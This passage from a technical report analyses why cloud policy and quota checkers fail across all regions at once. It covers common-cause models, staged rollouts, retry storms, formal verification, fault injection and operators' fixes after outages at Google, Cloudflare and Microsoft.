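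Without knowing how many changes of each type operators make, readers also can't tell from the public counts whether configuration errors lead in multi-region outages because each configuration change is especially dangerous or because operators make so many of them. If a company makes a thousand policy changes for every code release and each type causes one outage a year, a single policy change is a thousand times less likely to cause an outage than a code release.

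Incident reports lack data on near misses, and these studies contain little. Liu and colleagues describe several outages that Google's safeguards prevented, but these examples are too few to calculate how often the safeguards work. To calculate that rate, and to see whether policy changes are becoming safer, researchers would need regular totals of changes by type, bad changes stopped and outages caused. None of these studies provides all three for quota or permission data.

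## Models of why all regions fail together and why recovery is slow

Even without those totals, simple arithmetic can show what the risk of a worldwide outage depends on. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they come from a named outage or source.

### Forty regions and a shared cause

If *n* regions fail independently, each with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose a platform has 40 regions and the policy-checking service in each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The probability that all 40 fail in the same month is 0.01⁴⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁰, which is effectively zero.

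If a share *b* of each region's failures comes from a cause that affects every region at once, such as a bad record in replicated data, the probability that all regions fail is close to *b* × *p*, because independent failures add only about ((1 − *b*) × *p*)ⁿ. With *b* at 10% and *p* at 0.01 per month, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per month, or one worldwide failure in about 83 years. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for equipment such as the backup pumps of a nuclear plant, which may all share one design fault.

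Adding regions reduces *p*ⁿ, the chance that all regions fail together from independent causes, but does not change *b* × *p*, the chance that they fail from a common cause. Even if only one failure in a million had a common cause, such failures would account for practically all the risk of a worldwide outage. An operator can reduce the risk by making the service fail less often or by making its failures less likely to have a shared cause. Replicating policy data globally makes a shared cause more likely.

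Google's actual rate is evidently higher than one in 83 years, since faulty quota data led to worldwide failures in both December 2020 and June 2025. The model also oversimplifies by assuming that a common cause hits every region or none, whereas the quota change of February 2021 did much more damage in Iowa than in most other regions.

### How far a bad record gets

Staged propagation gives engineers time to stop a bad record before it reaches every region. Suppose an operator sends each policy change to one region, then to 3 more, then to 9 and finally to the remaining 27, waiting *w* minutes between stages. If engineers stop the rollout *d* minutes after a bad record reaches the first region, the record will have reached 1 stage plus *d*/*w* more, with *d*/*w* rounded down, up to a total of four.

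The table applies this plan to the time engineers needed in three outages. Google engineers found the cause of the June 2025 crash in 10 minutes. In February 2026, Cloudflare engineers stopped the deletion of prefixes after 50 minutes, and Microsoft engineers stopped the storage job after 195 minutes.

| Wait between stages | Start of the last stage | Regions harmed, stop after 10 min | After 50 min | After 195 min |
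|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour | 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stages that pass faster than engineers can react give no protection, as the second row shows. Once the wait exceeds the time to detection, extending it has no benefit, and the harm depends only on the size of the first stage. With ten regions in that stage, a quarter of the platform would still fail.

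A small first stage can also delay detection. A record that crashes the checker as soon as it is read, as in June 2025, can be detected immediately in any region. But suppose a fault appears only with an unusual type of request that arrives about once a minute across the whole platform. A region with 2.5% of the traffic would receive one every 40 minutes on average. If these requests arrive at random, there is about a 61% chance that none arrives during a 20-minute wait, in which case the record would move on to three more regions before anyone saw an error.

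The model also assumes that the fault becomes visible before the last stage, which did not happen in the Azure Front Door crash of October 2025.

### The price of waiting

Slow propagation has a cost when the new data is right. If an operator lowers a limit, regions that still have the old value go on admitting requests that the new one would refuse. Provided the customer was within the new limit at the start, the excess is at most

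*m* × *u* × *D*,

where *m* is the number of regions still on the old value, *u* is the rate at which the customer can start using more in each, and *D* is the delay.

Suppose a customer is running 1,000 accelerators when the operator lowers the global limit from 5,000 to 1,000, using the four-stage plan with one-hour waits. Each hour, the customer starts one eight-accelerator machine in every region that allows it. At first 39 regions still have the old limit, and the last of them get the new one after three hours, so the customer can exceed the new limit by at most 39 × 8 × 3 = 936 accelerators. The actual excess is lower because only 36 regions have the old limit in the second hour and 27 in the third, which gives 8 × (39 + 36 + 27) = 816.

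The excess would be about 27 with two-minute waits and 3,264 with four-hour waits. It could never exceed 4,000, the difference between the two limits, as long as every region counts usage worldwide. A customer who creates machines automatically might reach that ceiling within minutes, so the bound is useful only if something else restricts how fast customers can add machines. The extra accelerators may also keep running after the last region has the new limit, because the quota check happens when a machine starts.

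Whether the wait is worth this cost depends on how often changes are faulty. Suppose that an outage of one region costs $2 million, that each excess accelerator costs the operator $50, and that engineers always stop a bad change within the first hour. The one-hour plan costs 816 × $50 = $40,800 for each valid reduction of this kind and saves 39 × $2 million = $78 million for each faulty one. It saves money overall if more than about one change in 1,900 is faulty.

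The harm from delayed updates is harder to estimate for permissions. Granting one accelerator too many is a small loss, but a dismissed administrator may need only one successful request in one lagging region to delete a company's data. This is a good reason to keep a fast route for urgent revocations, but that route can still carry a bad change to every region at once, as in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025.

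### Restarting without a stampede

After engineers remove a bad record or switch off the code that reads it, the checkers must restart, and each must read policy data from a database. If *N* checkers each make one read and the database can serve *C* reads per second, the restarts must be spread over at least *N*/*C* seconds. With 60,000 checkers and 2,000 reads per second, the minimum is 30 seconds.

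This is a minimum, and the window grows to 25 minutes if each program makes 50 reads while starting. If ordinary requests already use three quarters of the database's capacity, the window also quadruples. The formula may also explain why Google's larger regions had the most trouble in June 2025, since a large region runs more copies of the checker but may not have a proportionally larger policy database. Google's two remedies in Iowa, which Ventrata reproduces, correspond to the two sides of the fraction. Limiting how fast new copies could start lengthened *W*, and sending reads to other databases raised *C*.

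Programs usually don't know *N* or *C*, but with randomized exponential backoff they can find a suitable window by trial. Before retrying, a program waits a random time within a window that doubles with each attempt. The table shows the resulting load from 60,000 programs if none has succeeded yet.

| Attempt after failure | Window | Average reads per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 second | 60,000 |
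| 2nd | 2 seconds | 30,000 |
| 3rd | 4 seconds | 15,000 |
| 4th | 8 seconds | 7,500 |
| 5th | 16 seconds | 3,750 |
| 6th | 32 seconds | 1,875 |

On the sixth attempt, about half a minute after the first failure, the load drops below the 2,000 reads per second that the database can serve. The waits must be random, because if every program waited exactly 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, all 60,000 would still arrive together each time. Programmers also commonly set a maximum wait, and if it is too short, the load stays above what the database can serve. With a maximum of 10 seconds, the programs would keep sending 6,000 reads per second, three times that limit.

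### Overload that outlasts its cause

Without backoff, a brief stampede can turn into a lasting failure. Suppose the same 60,000 programs read at once, and each retries immediately if it gets no answer within five seconds. In the first five seconds the database answers 10,000 of them. The other 50,000 send new reads, but their old ones are still in the queue and take the database 25 seconds to process. By then the new reads have expired too. Every five seconds the queue gains 50,000 reads and loses 10,000, and the database spends all its time answering expired reads. If it discarded them instead, it would serve all the programs within 30 seconds.

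Bronson and colleagues named this kind of breakdown a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a surge of requests, overloads a system, and a sustaining effect, such as retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. The system stays busy but does almost no useful work. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the paper, welcomed the attention to such problems but thought the paper overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers had long known of them.

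Charapko (2024) describes a system that can serve 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. A spike pushes it past 1,000, and failed requests come back as retries. When the spike ends, demand returns to 750, but the retries keep the total above capacity. The system recovers only if demand falls below 500. This threshold fits a system in which each failed request leads to one retry, because 500 requests and 500 retries make 1,000. With *r* retries for each request and a capacity of *C*, demand has to fall below *C*/(1 + *r*), so three retries would lower the threshold to 250.

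Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, divide a system's possible loads into a stable and a vulnerable state. In Charapko's example, the system is stable below 500 requests per second and recovers from any temporary overload by itself. Between 500 and 1,000, it is vulnerable. It works normally, but a large or long enough trigger can cause a metastable failure. Operators accept this risk because staying in the stable state would leave half of the capacity idle. Caches add to this risk. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database that can handle 300 requests per second supports 3,000 because a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

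A loss of capacity can also trigger the failure, just as a rise in load can. Once failing, a system can keep itself in that state by losing capacity as well as by generating extra work. At Twitter, for example, Huang and colleagues found that garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory, kept an overloaded service slow. A faulty record or a bad release mostly reduces a policy checker's capacity, so the failure can start without any extra requests from customers.

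Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to see how common the pattern is. They found 21 likely cases and added the one at Twitter. Four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, including an April 2020 outage at Google that affected its permission service, IAM, for about three hours. Many of the outages lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

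Engineers ended over 55% of these failures by shedding load, that is, refusing or dropping some requests so that the rest could succeed. This figure partly reflects how the cases were found, since Huang and colleagues treated load shedding as one of the signs of a metastable failure. They also had to use judgment where a report did not make the sustaining effect clear. The cases show that the pattern recurs at many companies, but not what share of all outages it causes.

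Later work has tried to predict such failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) simulates a single server whose queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load went down. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing formulas, simulations and test services that imitate real ones, so that engineers can estimate the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states.

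These tools may still miss part of the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for not explaining the underlying causes. It also points out that some important metastable incidents involve no overload, so an operator who looks only for retry storms would miss them.

### Load as the trigger: Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, heavy traffic triggered a latent bug in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. These servers don't check quotas, but the outage closely followed the same pattern. An ordinary rise in load made servers around the world fail, and waiting requests then made them fail again.

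The bug came from a Windows update that Microsoft had made for these gateways in July. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the bug caused lock contention, in which many parts of a program wait for exclusive use of the same resource, until the server ran out of memory and processing power. The effect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines.

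Three conditions then coincided. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft's systems had automatically moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, to the same gateways about 15 hours before the outage, and that nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of use. The third condition was the daily peak in North America. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. In the final report, Microsoft also wrote that the gateways would normally have coped with all three conditions together.

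Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, since 1/0.86 is 1.16. When servers began to freeze, automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the rest had received all the usual traffic, each would have carried more than five times its normal load.

The common-cause model does not cover this route to worldwide failure. In that model, failures are either shared from the start or independent, but here each failure made the next more likely. Microsoft had barriers that should have kept trouble in one region from spreading to others, but they did not work. Office Watch noted that the preliminary report did not explain why.

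Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Undoing recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old. Engineers started to install a repair at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, about 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia and the Pacific.

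According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft counts the outage from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses internet traffic measurements and puts it at almost 18 hours, from 17:35 to about 11:20. The shorter figure is closer to what Redmond (2026) experienced as a user. He wrote in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email was out for nearly 18 hours. Microsoft's longer period includes the last partial problems.

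The North American working day ended hours before the repair, yet most users still had no email, which fits a metastable failure. The fit is imperfect because the bug was still in place and offices in Asia and Europe were opening. Engineers also repaired the code while controlling the load, so the outage doesn't show whether reducing the load alone would have been enough.

### Was the herd effect the root cause in June 2025?

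In *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, Borrill (2026) argues that the herd effect, not the null pointer, was the root cause of Google's June 2025 outage. The paper is mainly about how computers store files, and the claim appears in an appendix on outages. Borrill argues more broadly that systems treat uncertainty as failure and respond with retries, which turn local faults into worldwide ones. His only source for the June outage is Google's incident report, so readers can test the claim against it.

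Without the null pointer error, Service Control would not have crashed on the blank fields, so no restarting copies would have overloaded the database. With the error but proper backoff, Service Control would still have crashed in every region and stayed down until the bypass switch was in place, about 40 minutes later. But Iowa might then have recovered along with the smaller regions instead of two hours after them.

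Measuring the outage in region-minutes (one region down for one minute) puts bounds on each contribution. For a platform of 40 regions, the 40 minutes before the switch come to 1,600 region-minutes. If the herd effect delayed only Iowa, it added 120 region-minutes, or 7% of the total. If it also kept all the other regions down until 12:48, when the last of them recovered, it added about 3,360, or 68%. The true share must be lower than 68%, because smaller regions began to recover as soon as the switch was in place.

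Borrill's claim has some support in the theory of metastable failures. Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause of such a failure is the behavior of the whole system rather than a particular bug, since many different triggers could start the same self-sustaining loop. The argument fits Iowa reasonably well, where the database stayed overloaded after the faulty check was off and recovered once engineers reduced the load. Google did not publish the number of reads or retries, so a large backlog of restarts without such a loop could also explain the overload.

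The reasoning does not apply to the first 40 minutes. The failure was not metastable then because its trigger, the blank fields, was still in the database. Google likewise blamed the null pointer for the crash, in a passage quoted by Cyber Security News, and described the herd effect only as a problem during the restart.

Borrill also says that the outage lasted seven hours and that the herd effect extended it "for hours". The seven-hour figure includes the late recovery of Vertex AI, which Google did not attribute to the herd effect. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that missing backoff probably caused most of the extra two hours in Iowa and some of the delay in other large regions. Adding backoff alone would still have left policy checks down worldwide for 40 minutes.

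## Experiments and proofs on policy-checking software

Engineers can find out before an outage whether a policy checker would survive a bad record. Some have proved mathematically that a checker makes the right decisions. Others have deliberately corrupted stored data, or run the real code on new settings before releasing them. Most of this work was done before blank fields crashed Google's Service Control in June 2025, so that crash is a useful test case for these methods.

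### A proof for the AWS authorization engine

AWS reports that the authorization engine in IAM, its permission service, receives more than 1.2 billion requests per second. By 2019, AWS engineers struggled to be confident that a complex change to the engine's Java code would not disrupt customers. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how they spent four years building a replacement that they could prove correct.

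They began with a specification, a short and exact description of what the engine should decide. Its core looks like this in simplified form:

```
if a matching rule denies the request:         explicit deny
else if a matching rule allows the request:    allow
else:                                          implicit deny
```

To check the specification itself, they proved 52 statements that should follow from it, including that a denial always overrides a permission. They then wrote a faster program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that each part returns the same result as the specification on every input. Such a proof does not limit how long the program takes, so it would not have revealed the problem with Cloudflare's firewall pattern of July 2019, which found the right matches too slowly.

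A custom compiler turned the Dafny program into about 3,300 lines of Java. The proof doesn't cover this compiler, so the engineers tested it on random programs. They also ran a separate tool on the Java code to confirm that it never follows a null pointer, the mistake that caused the June 2025 crash.

The specification could still differ from the old engine, whose behavior customers relied on. Throughout 2023 the engineers therefore used shadow testing, in which the new engine evaluated real requests alongside the old one without affecting the outcome. They started with 0.1% of the samples and worked up to all of them. They found seven mismatches, all due to errors or gaps in the specification. In one, they had left milliseconds out of dates and times as unnecessary, but this sometimes changed the decision. The eighth version matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, or about twelve days of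 traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS switched engines in early 2024 without incident, and the new one is about three times as fast.

If Google had built its quota check this way, either the proof checker or the null-pointer tool should have rejected code that ignored the possibility of a blank field. But the AWS engine receives policies that other software has already read and converted into Java objects, so a malformed record that crashed that software would cause an outage despite the proof. The proof also does not cover replication or the load from many copies restarting at once. Shadow testing would probably have missed the June 2025 bug, because real traffic contained no record that could trigger it until the day of the outage.

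Proofs can also slow down repairs. At one stage, most changes to the AWS code or tools broke at least one proof, even an unrelated one, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The engineers rewrote the most fragile proofs and cut their number from 41 to 4. An operator whose checker has been proved correct would still want a way to bypass it in an emergency.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) proves the correctness of a compiler and of the program that generates the statements that must be proved to verify code, so programmers have to trust fewer tools. The proofs cover a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and method calls. They do not extend to AWS's engine, because it depends on its own compiler to Java.

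### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

AWS also developed Cedar, a language in which programmers write permission rules for their own applications. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that takes less work than proving the production code correct. The developers wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it denies any request that no rule permits, that a matching prohibition always overrides a permission, that rule order doesn't matter and that every evaluation ends. They wrote the production code separately in Rust. Every day, they generate millions of random policies and requests and check that the model and the code give the same answers.

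Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes before use. One bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs that random tests were very unlikely to generate. The random tests found 21 other bugs.

The bugs that both methods missed most closely resemble the June 2025 outage. Cedar's parser, which reads the text of a policy, crashed on certain malformed policies. The parser has no Lean model, and the test generators produced only policies with correct syntax. The engineers had also tested the parser on random bytes and found no bugs, perhaps because random bytes rarely resemble a policy enough to get far into the parser. A function that fills in policy templates could also crash on invalid input, and no random test called it.

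Cedar handles missing data better once it has loaded a policy. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that requires a policy to check that an optional attribute is present before using it. If an unvalidated policy tries to use a missing attribute, the engine ignores that policy and continues. This may refuse legitimate requests if the policy was a permission, or admit requests that should have been blocked if it was a prohibition. The validator's guarantee also assumes that the data has the declared form. If programmers declare a field as required but the database accepts a blank, the validator will approve a policy that fails on the blank.

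Cedar's tools can also compare two versions of a policy. *AutoCedar* (2026), which has a language model write Cedar policies, relies on a tool that decides whether two policies permit exactly the same requests and, if they don't, produces a request on which they differ. Ordinary tests compare policies only on a limited set of requests. An operator could use the tool to confirm that a change meant to add permissions does not remove any. This would help catch mistakes in the rules, but it would not prevent the software from crashing while loading them.

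### A proof that covers changes to the rules

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, built a small gateway whose proof also covers its rules. For each request, the gateway writes the user's role and permissions, the request and up to eight rules into a 75-byte block. A proof tool established that, whatever the block contains, the check finishes, stays within its memory and admits only requests that satisfy at least one rule and the rate limit. Administrators therefore need no new proof when they edit rules on a running gateway, and a malformed rule in the block cannot crash the check.

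Blank fields could still make the gateway admit requests it should refuse. A gateway with no active rules refuses everything, because unused rule slots hold a marker that no request can match. But suppose a rule for one web address requires the administrator role and permission to change settings, and an error sets both requirements to zero. Every user has a role of at least zero and satisfies an empty list of required permissions, so the gateway would admit anyone to that address who used an allowed method and stayed under the rate limit. The gateway checks updates for the sender's role, the rate limit and the number of rules, but these checks would not catch the error. The proof by Iammongkol and colleagues would still hold, because it shows that the gateway enforces its rules faithfully, not that the rules are safe.

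The method is also far from cloud scale. The proof for 24 rules took 16 times as much memory as the proof for 8, and the tool ran out of memory at 32. Splitting the rules into groups and proving each group separately avoids this limit, but a system like Google's Zanzibar holds trillions of permission records.

### Corrupting stored data on purpose

*Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (Barletta, Cinque and colleagues, 2024) applies fault injection to Kubernetes, deliberately introducing errors and recording what happens. Kubernetes keeps the desired and actual state of a whole cluster of machines in one database, and its controllers continually work to make the two match. A wrong value in the database can therefore cause every controller that reads it to act incorrectly.

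In each experiment, the researchers reset a five-machine cluster and ran a routine task, such as starting programs, adding copies of them or moving them off a failed machine. During the task, they altered one piece of data on its way to the database by flipping a single bit, substituting a value such as zero or an empty string, or dropping the update. Meanwhile, a test client sent 20 requests per second to a small web application. The researchers counted two kinds of system-wide failure: a stall, in which running programs continued but the cluster could no longer respond properly to changes, and an outage, in which most services failed.

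| Altered data | Experiments | Stalls | Outages | System-wide failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flipped | 5,217 | 134 | 7 | 2.7% |
| Value replaced | 3,060 | 111 | 30 | 4.6% |
| Update dropped | 505 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 8,782 | 245 | 37 | 3.2% |

Replaced values caused outages about seven times as often as flipped bits, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the researchers ran extra experiments replacing values in fields that had already proved dangerous. The overall 3.2% is a share of deliberate errors, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary changes bring down a cluster.

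Many of the worst failures came from fields that link one object to another. In one example, a flipped bit in a label kept a controller from recognizing its own programs. It kept starting new ones, which filled the cluster and displaced customers' applications.

Extra copies of the database did not help. When the researchers repeated 360 experiments on the most critical fields with three control-plane machines instead of one, the results did not differ significantly, because all the copies held the same wrong value. This directly supports the common-cause model, though the test used one small cluster rather than several regions. Checks on incoming data helped only partly. When the researchers flipped bits in messages from other components, 587 of 1,639 altered values (36%) still reached the database. The checks could detect an invalid format but often missed a wrong value in a valid format.

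A similar campaign on Service Control might have found the June 2025 bug, since the method included replacing values with blanks. But Barletta and colleagues altered only fields that they had seen in use during normal tasks, so Google's engineers would have had to include a policy with the new quota fields in their trial for those fields to be blanked out.

Most fault-injection tools could not have reproduced the Service Control outage. In *Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection*, Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi (2025) ran 11,965 scenarios with failures of programs, machines and networks. They compared seven widely used tools and found that none could inject faults into the control plane. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) likewise describes the common tools as injecting program, network, disk and clock faults. Kubernetes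 handles simple faults of this kind well, and Barletta's team saw it recover every time in preliminary trials with such tools. Stopping a few copies of Service Control would probably have shown only that healthy copies restart.

A fault can also appear harmless because it never took effect. In the *Mutiny!* experiments, about 68% of the alterations had no visible effect on the cluster, but in 18% of all experiments, no component requested the altered object afterwards. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a set of test cases for diagnosing cloud failures, accepts an injection only after confirming that the fault is active and has produced the expected failure.

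### Running the code on new settings before release

Configuration testing checks a change that an operator wants to make. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) ran the existing software tests of five open-source data systems with the proposed settings instead of the defaults. The paper tried this on 64 real failures, using only tests from the software version in which each failure had occurred.

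The unmodified tests caught 51 of the 64 failures (80%), and they caught 62 (97%) after the researchers rewrote some of the tests. The lower figure is the better guide to what an operator could expect, because the researchers knew which settings had caused the failures when they chose which tests to rewrite. In 13 of the failures, a valid setting had exposed a bug in the code, as the peering quotas did at Google in February 2021. The tests caught 11 of these, which checking only the values would have missed.

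Results were weaker for made-up errors. Without rewriting, the tests missed 300 of 1,055, or 28%. About a quarter of the missed errors had no visible effect because the software corrected or hid them. Most of the others went undetected because no test exposed the problem or checked for it.

Both real failures that escaped detection were in code that no test ran. The same gap could have hidden the June 2025 bug. A test that ran the new quota check on the actual record would have crashed before release, but Google has not said whether it had a test that reached that code. Time is another obstacle, because Google's quota data reached every region in seconds. Checking one configuration file took about 2 to 48 minutes, depending on the system, even after the researchers excluded slow tests.

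Meta tries changes on live servers instead. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, by a Meta engineer, describes a system that can deliver new settings to more than a million servers within seconds. Before a change goes out, an automatic process finds the services that read the setting, applies the change to a few of their servers and compares the health of those servers with that of the rest. If any service gets worse, the process blocks the change. This process covers more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident.

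False alarms limit how many such trials an operator can run. If each trial wrongly blocks 1% of safe changes and a change must pass 100 independent trials, only 37% of safe changes (0.99¹⁰⁰) get through. Meta measures each trial's false alarm rate by running it on a setting that no service reads, and skips trials that fail too often. This cut false alarms substantially, but a skipped trial might have caught one later large incident. Meta also reports that configuration changes now trigger a smaller proportion of its large incidents, but it gives no figures and introduced other protections in the same period, so the trials may not explain the whole decline.

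Of these methods, a live trial would most likely have caught the blank fields, because Service Control crashed as soon as it read them. Google would have needed to keep the record out of the other regions and send requests that used the record to the trial copy. The trial would not have revealed the herd effect in Iowa, because a few restarting copies put little load on a database.

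## What operators changed after the outages and what happened next

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft all promised fixes after their outages. If the fixes work, a bad change should reach fewer regions, and services should more often keep running on older data. Later incidents provide a rough test of this, but worldwide outages are so rare that a year without one is only weak evidence that the fixes worked.

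### Google's promises of June 2025

After the recovery, Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy pushes until it had fully repaired the system. In the report that Ventrata reproduces, it also made seven commitments:

- Split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails.
- Audit every system that reads globally replicated data, and spread such data in steps, with time to detect faults.
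- Put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default.
- Improve code analysis and testing so that programs handle errors correctly.
- Make sure that its systems use randomized exponential backoff.
- Give customers the information they need faster.
- Keep monitoring and status notices running even when Google Cloud is down.

The second commitment is the most demanding for Google because it applies even when the business wants changes, such as those to quota settings, to take effect everywhere at once.

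Google does not appear to have reported completing any of the seven or announced the end of the freeze. It may have finished the work without saying so, but the report set no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether anything is late. By contrast, after a power failure in London in October 2026, Google Cloud (2026) gave a completion or target date for each repair to the data center, though it gave none for the two repairs to its cloud services, one of which was to notify customers faster.

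### Cloudflare's Code Orange

On 19 December 2025, two weeks after its second large outage in three weeks, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a program that took priority over all its other work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set three goals for the end of March 2026: staged rollouts for configuration changes, sensible behavior when a component fails, and emergency access that works during an outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion report announced on 1 May 2026 that the work was done.

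Engineers built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if health worsens. A team can use it for a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a switch like the one in December. Before Snapstone, each team had to build its own staged rollout for settings, and many did not.

Cloudflare says this protection covers its internal changes "in most cases". It doesn't say whether customers' settings, which also spread worldwide in seconds, now go out in stages. The omission matters because the Azure Front Door crash of October 2025 began with valid changes by customers.

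The company also divided its Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. Updates go first to a copy that serves only nonpaying customers. Engineers still made frequent changes, starting more than 50 of these staged rollouts in one seven-day period.

Cloudflare created emergency backup authorization routes to 18 important internal services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 employees on 7 April. It also wrote a set of coding rules that AI reviewers check automatically. One bans `unwrap`, the call that crashed its proxy in November, except in tests and build scripts.

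One of the program's own changes caused the outage of 20 February 2026, as Hochstein noted first in his comments. Cloudflare considered manual changes to customers' address records risky and was replacing them with automated ones, and the new automatic task deleted the wrong records. According to Tuber and Trumic, Cloudflare was building a system to quickly restore an earlier snapshot of the records, but it was not yet in use. They also promised a circuit breaker, which halts deployment when changes happen too fast or too broadly. The completion report mentions neither the February outage nor the circuit breaker.

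Cloudflare seems to have had no later worldwide outage of the same kind. In August 2026, the completion report was still the newest entry in Cloudflare's *post mortem* listing, but the listing omits the February outage, so it is incomplete. CRN's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 also includes no later Cloudflare failure. On 26 November, the company's dashboard and some of its APIs partly failed, according to a notice copied in outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). Cached files and website security features were unaffected.

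Seven months is a short test of the repairs. Faulty rules or settings broke Cloudflare's network at least three times in the 77 months from July 2019 to December 2025. If such outages occurred at random at that rate, there would be about a 75% chance of seven months without one, even if the repairs had no effect.

### Microsoft's target dates

In its preliminary review of the February 2026 storage and identity outage, Microsoft promised to correct the selection of target accounts and limit sudden surges of traffic by the end of that month. It scheduled more spare capacity and a practiced way of reversing such jobs for April, less aggressive retries for June, and better separation between paired regions for July. In its reviews of two Azure failures in September, Microsoft did not say whether it had met these dates.

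They also give no update on Azure Front Door. The causes of its October 2025 crash suggest that it needed two repairs: health checks that continue until a server has deleted its old settings, and stored settings that remain usable after a crash. The ExpressRoute gateways that failed in September 2026 also had health checks that ended too early. Microsoft expects to fix the gateways' checks by March 2027, 17 months after the Front Door crash.

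Longer observation would also have helped in the 22 December 2025 outage of Azure's Privileged Identity Management, which lets administrators take on powerful roles for a limited time. Microsoft began rolling out a change to the service's database settings on 15 December, and the first stages looked healthy. Late on Friday 19 December the change reached a stage with a heavier workload, but customers noticed nothing until Monday morning, 58 hours later. The change made each request use more processor time, but the overload protection counted only the number of requests, so it never engaged.

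Some customers had trouble using their roles for more than ten hours. Engineers eventually reversed the change before they had connected it to the outage. A rollout stage that lasts one weekend can miss a fault that only weekday traffic triggers, and by the time errors appear, engineers may no longer suspect the change.

### Six incidents at Google in 2026

Google Cloud's public feed lists six incidents that began between 14 July and 20 October 2026. The last column compares each disruption's start time in Google's final reports with the time of the first public notice.

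| Date (Pacific time) | Cause | Regions disrupted | Delay before first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | A network setting exposed a gap in routing software | Melbourne and Frankfurt | 3 h 24 min |
| 15 July | Power and cooling failures | Netherlands | 3 h 52 min |
| 20 August | Fiber maintenance | Oregon | 1 h 45 min |
| 1 September | A technician unplugged network fibers | Iowa | 1 h 22 min |
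| 8 October | A storage setting sent traffic to overloaded machines | Iowa | 7 h 24 min |
| 19 October | A power failure | London | 2 h 36 min |

Five of the six disruptions affected only one region and the customers elsewhere who depended on it. This is a good result for regional isolation, but a weak test of Google's promise to roll out policy data in stages, because four incidents had physical causes and neither of the two faulty settings concerned quotas or permissions.

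The Oregon incident is the most relevant to authorization. Maintenance on 20 August cut the network capacity between data centers, automatic rerouting failed, and the remaining links became congested. Delays in the Spanner database then caused errors in many services, including IAM, Google's permission service. The disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. Early notices gave the location as both Oregon and "Global", but Google wrote in its final report (Google Cloud's *Service Health*, 2026) that services in other regions kept working. Google did not say whether services in Oregon reused earlier permission decisions while IAM was slow.

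The July network incident looks more like the June 2025 outage. The new setting had a valid format, so it passed the automatic checks, but it exposed a gap in the software that programs network routes. Some customers with VMware clusters spanning two sites lost connections between the two halves. The network's health checks used different addresses and did not detect the failures. Engineers restored the last known good setting by hand, and the incident ended after 10 hours and 40 minutes. Google did not report how many regions had received the setting, so the damage may have been limited because few regions host such clusters.

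The storage setting of 8 October was meant to relieve a capacity shortage in Iowa, which probably explains why it did no harm elsewhere. Google then promised to try such changes in smaller regions before using them in large, busy ones. The problem returned the next day because engineers had only partly reversed one feature. The two disruptions together lasted just over 18 hours.

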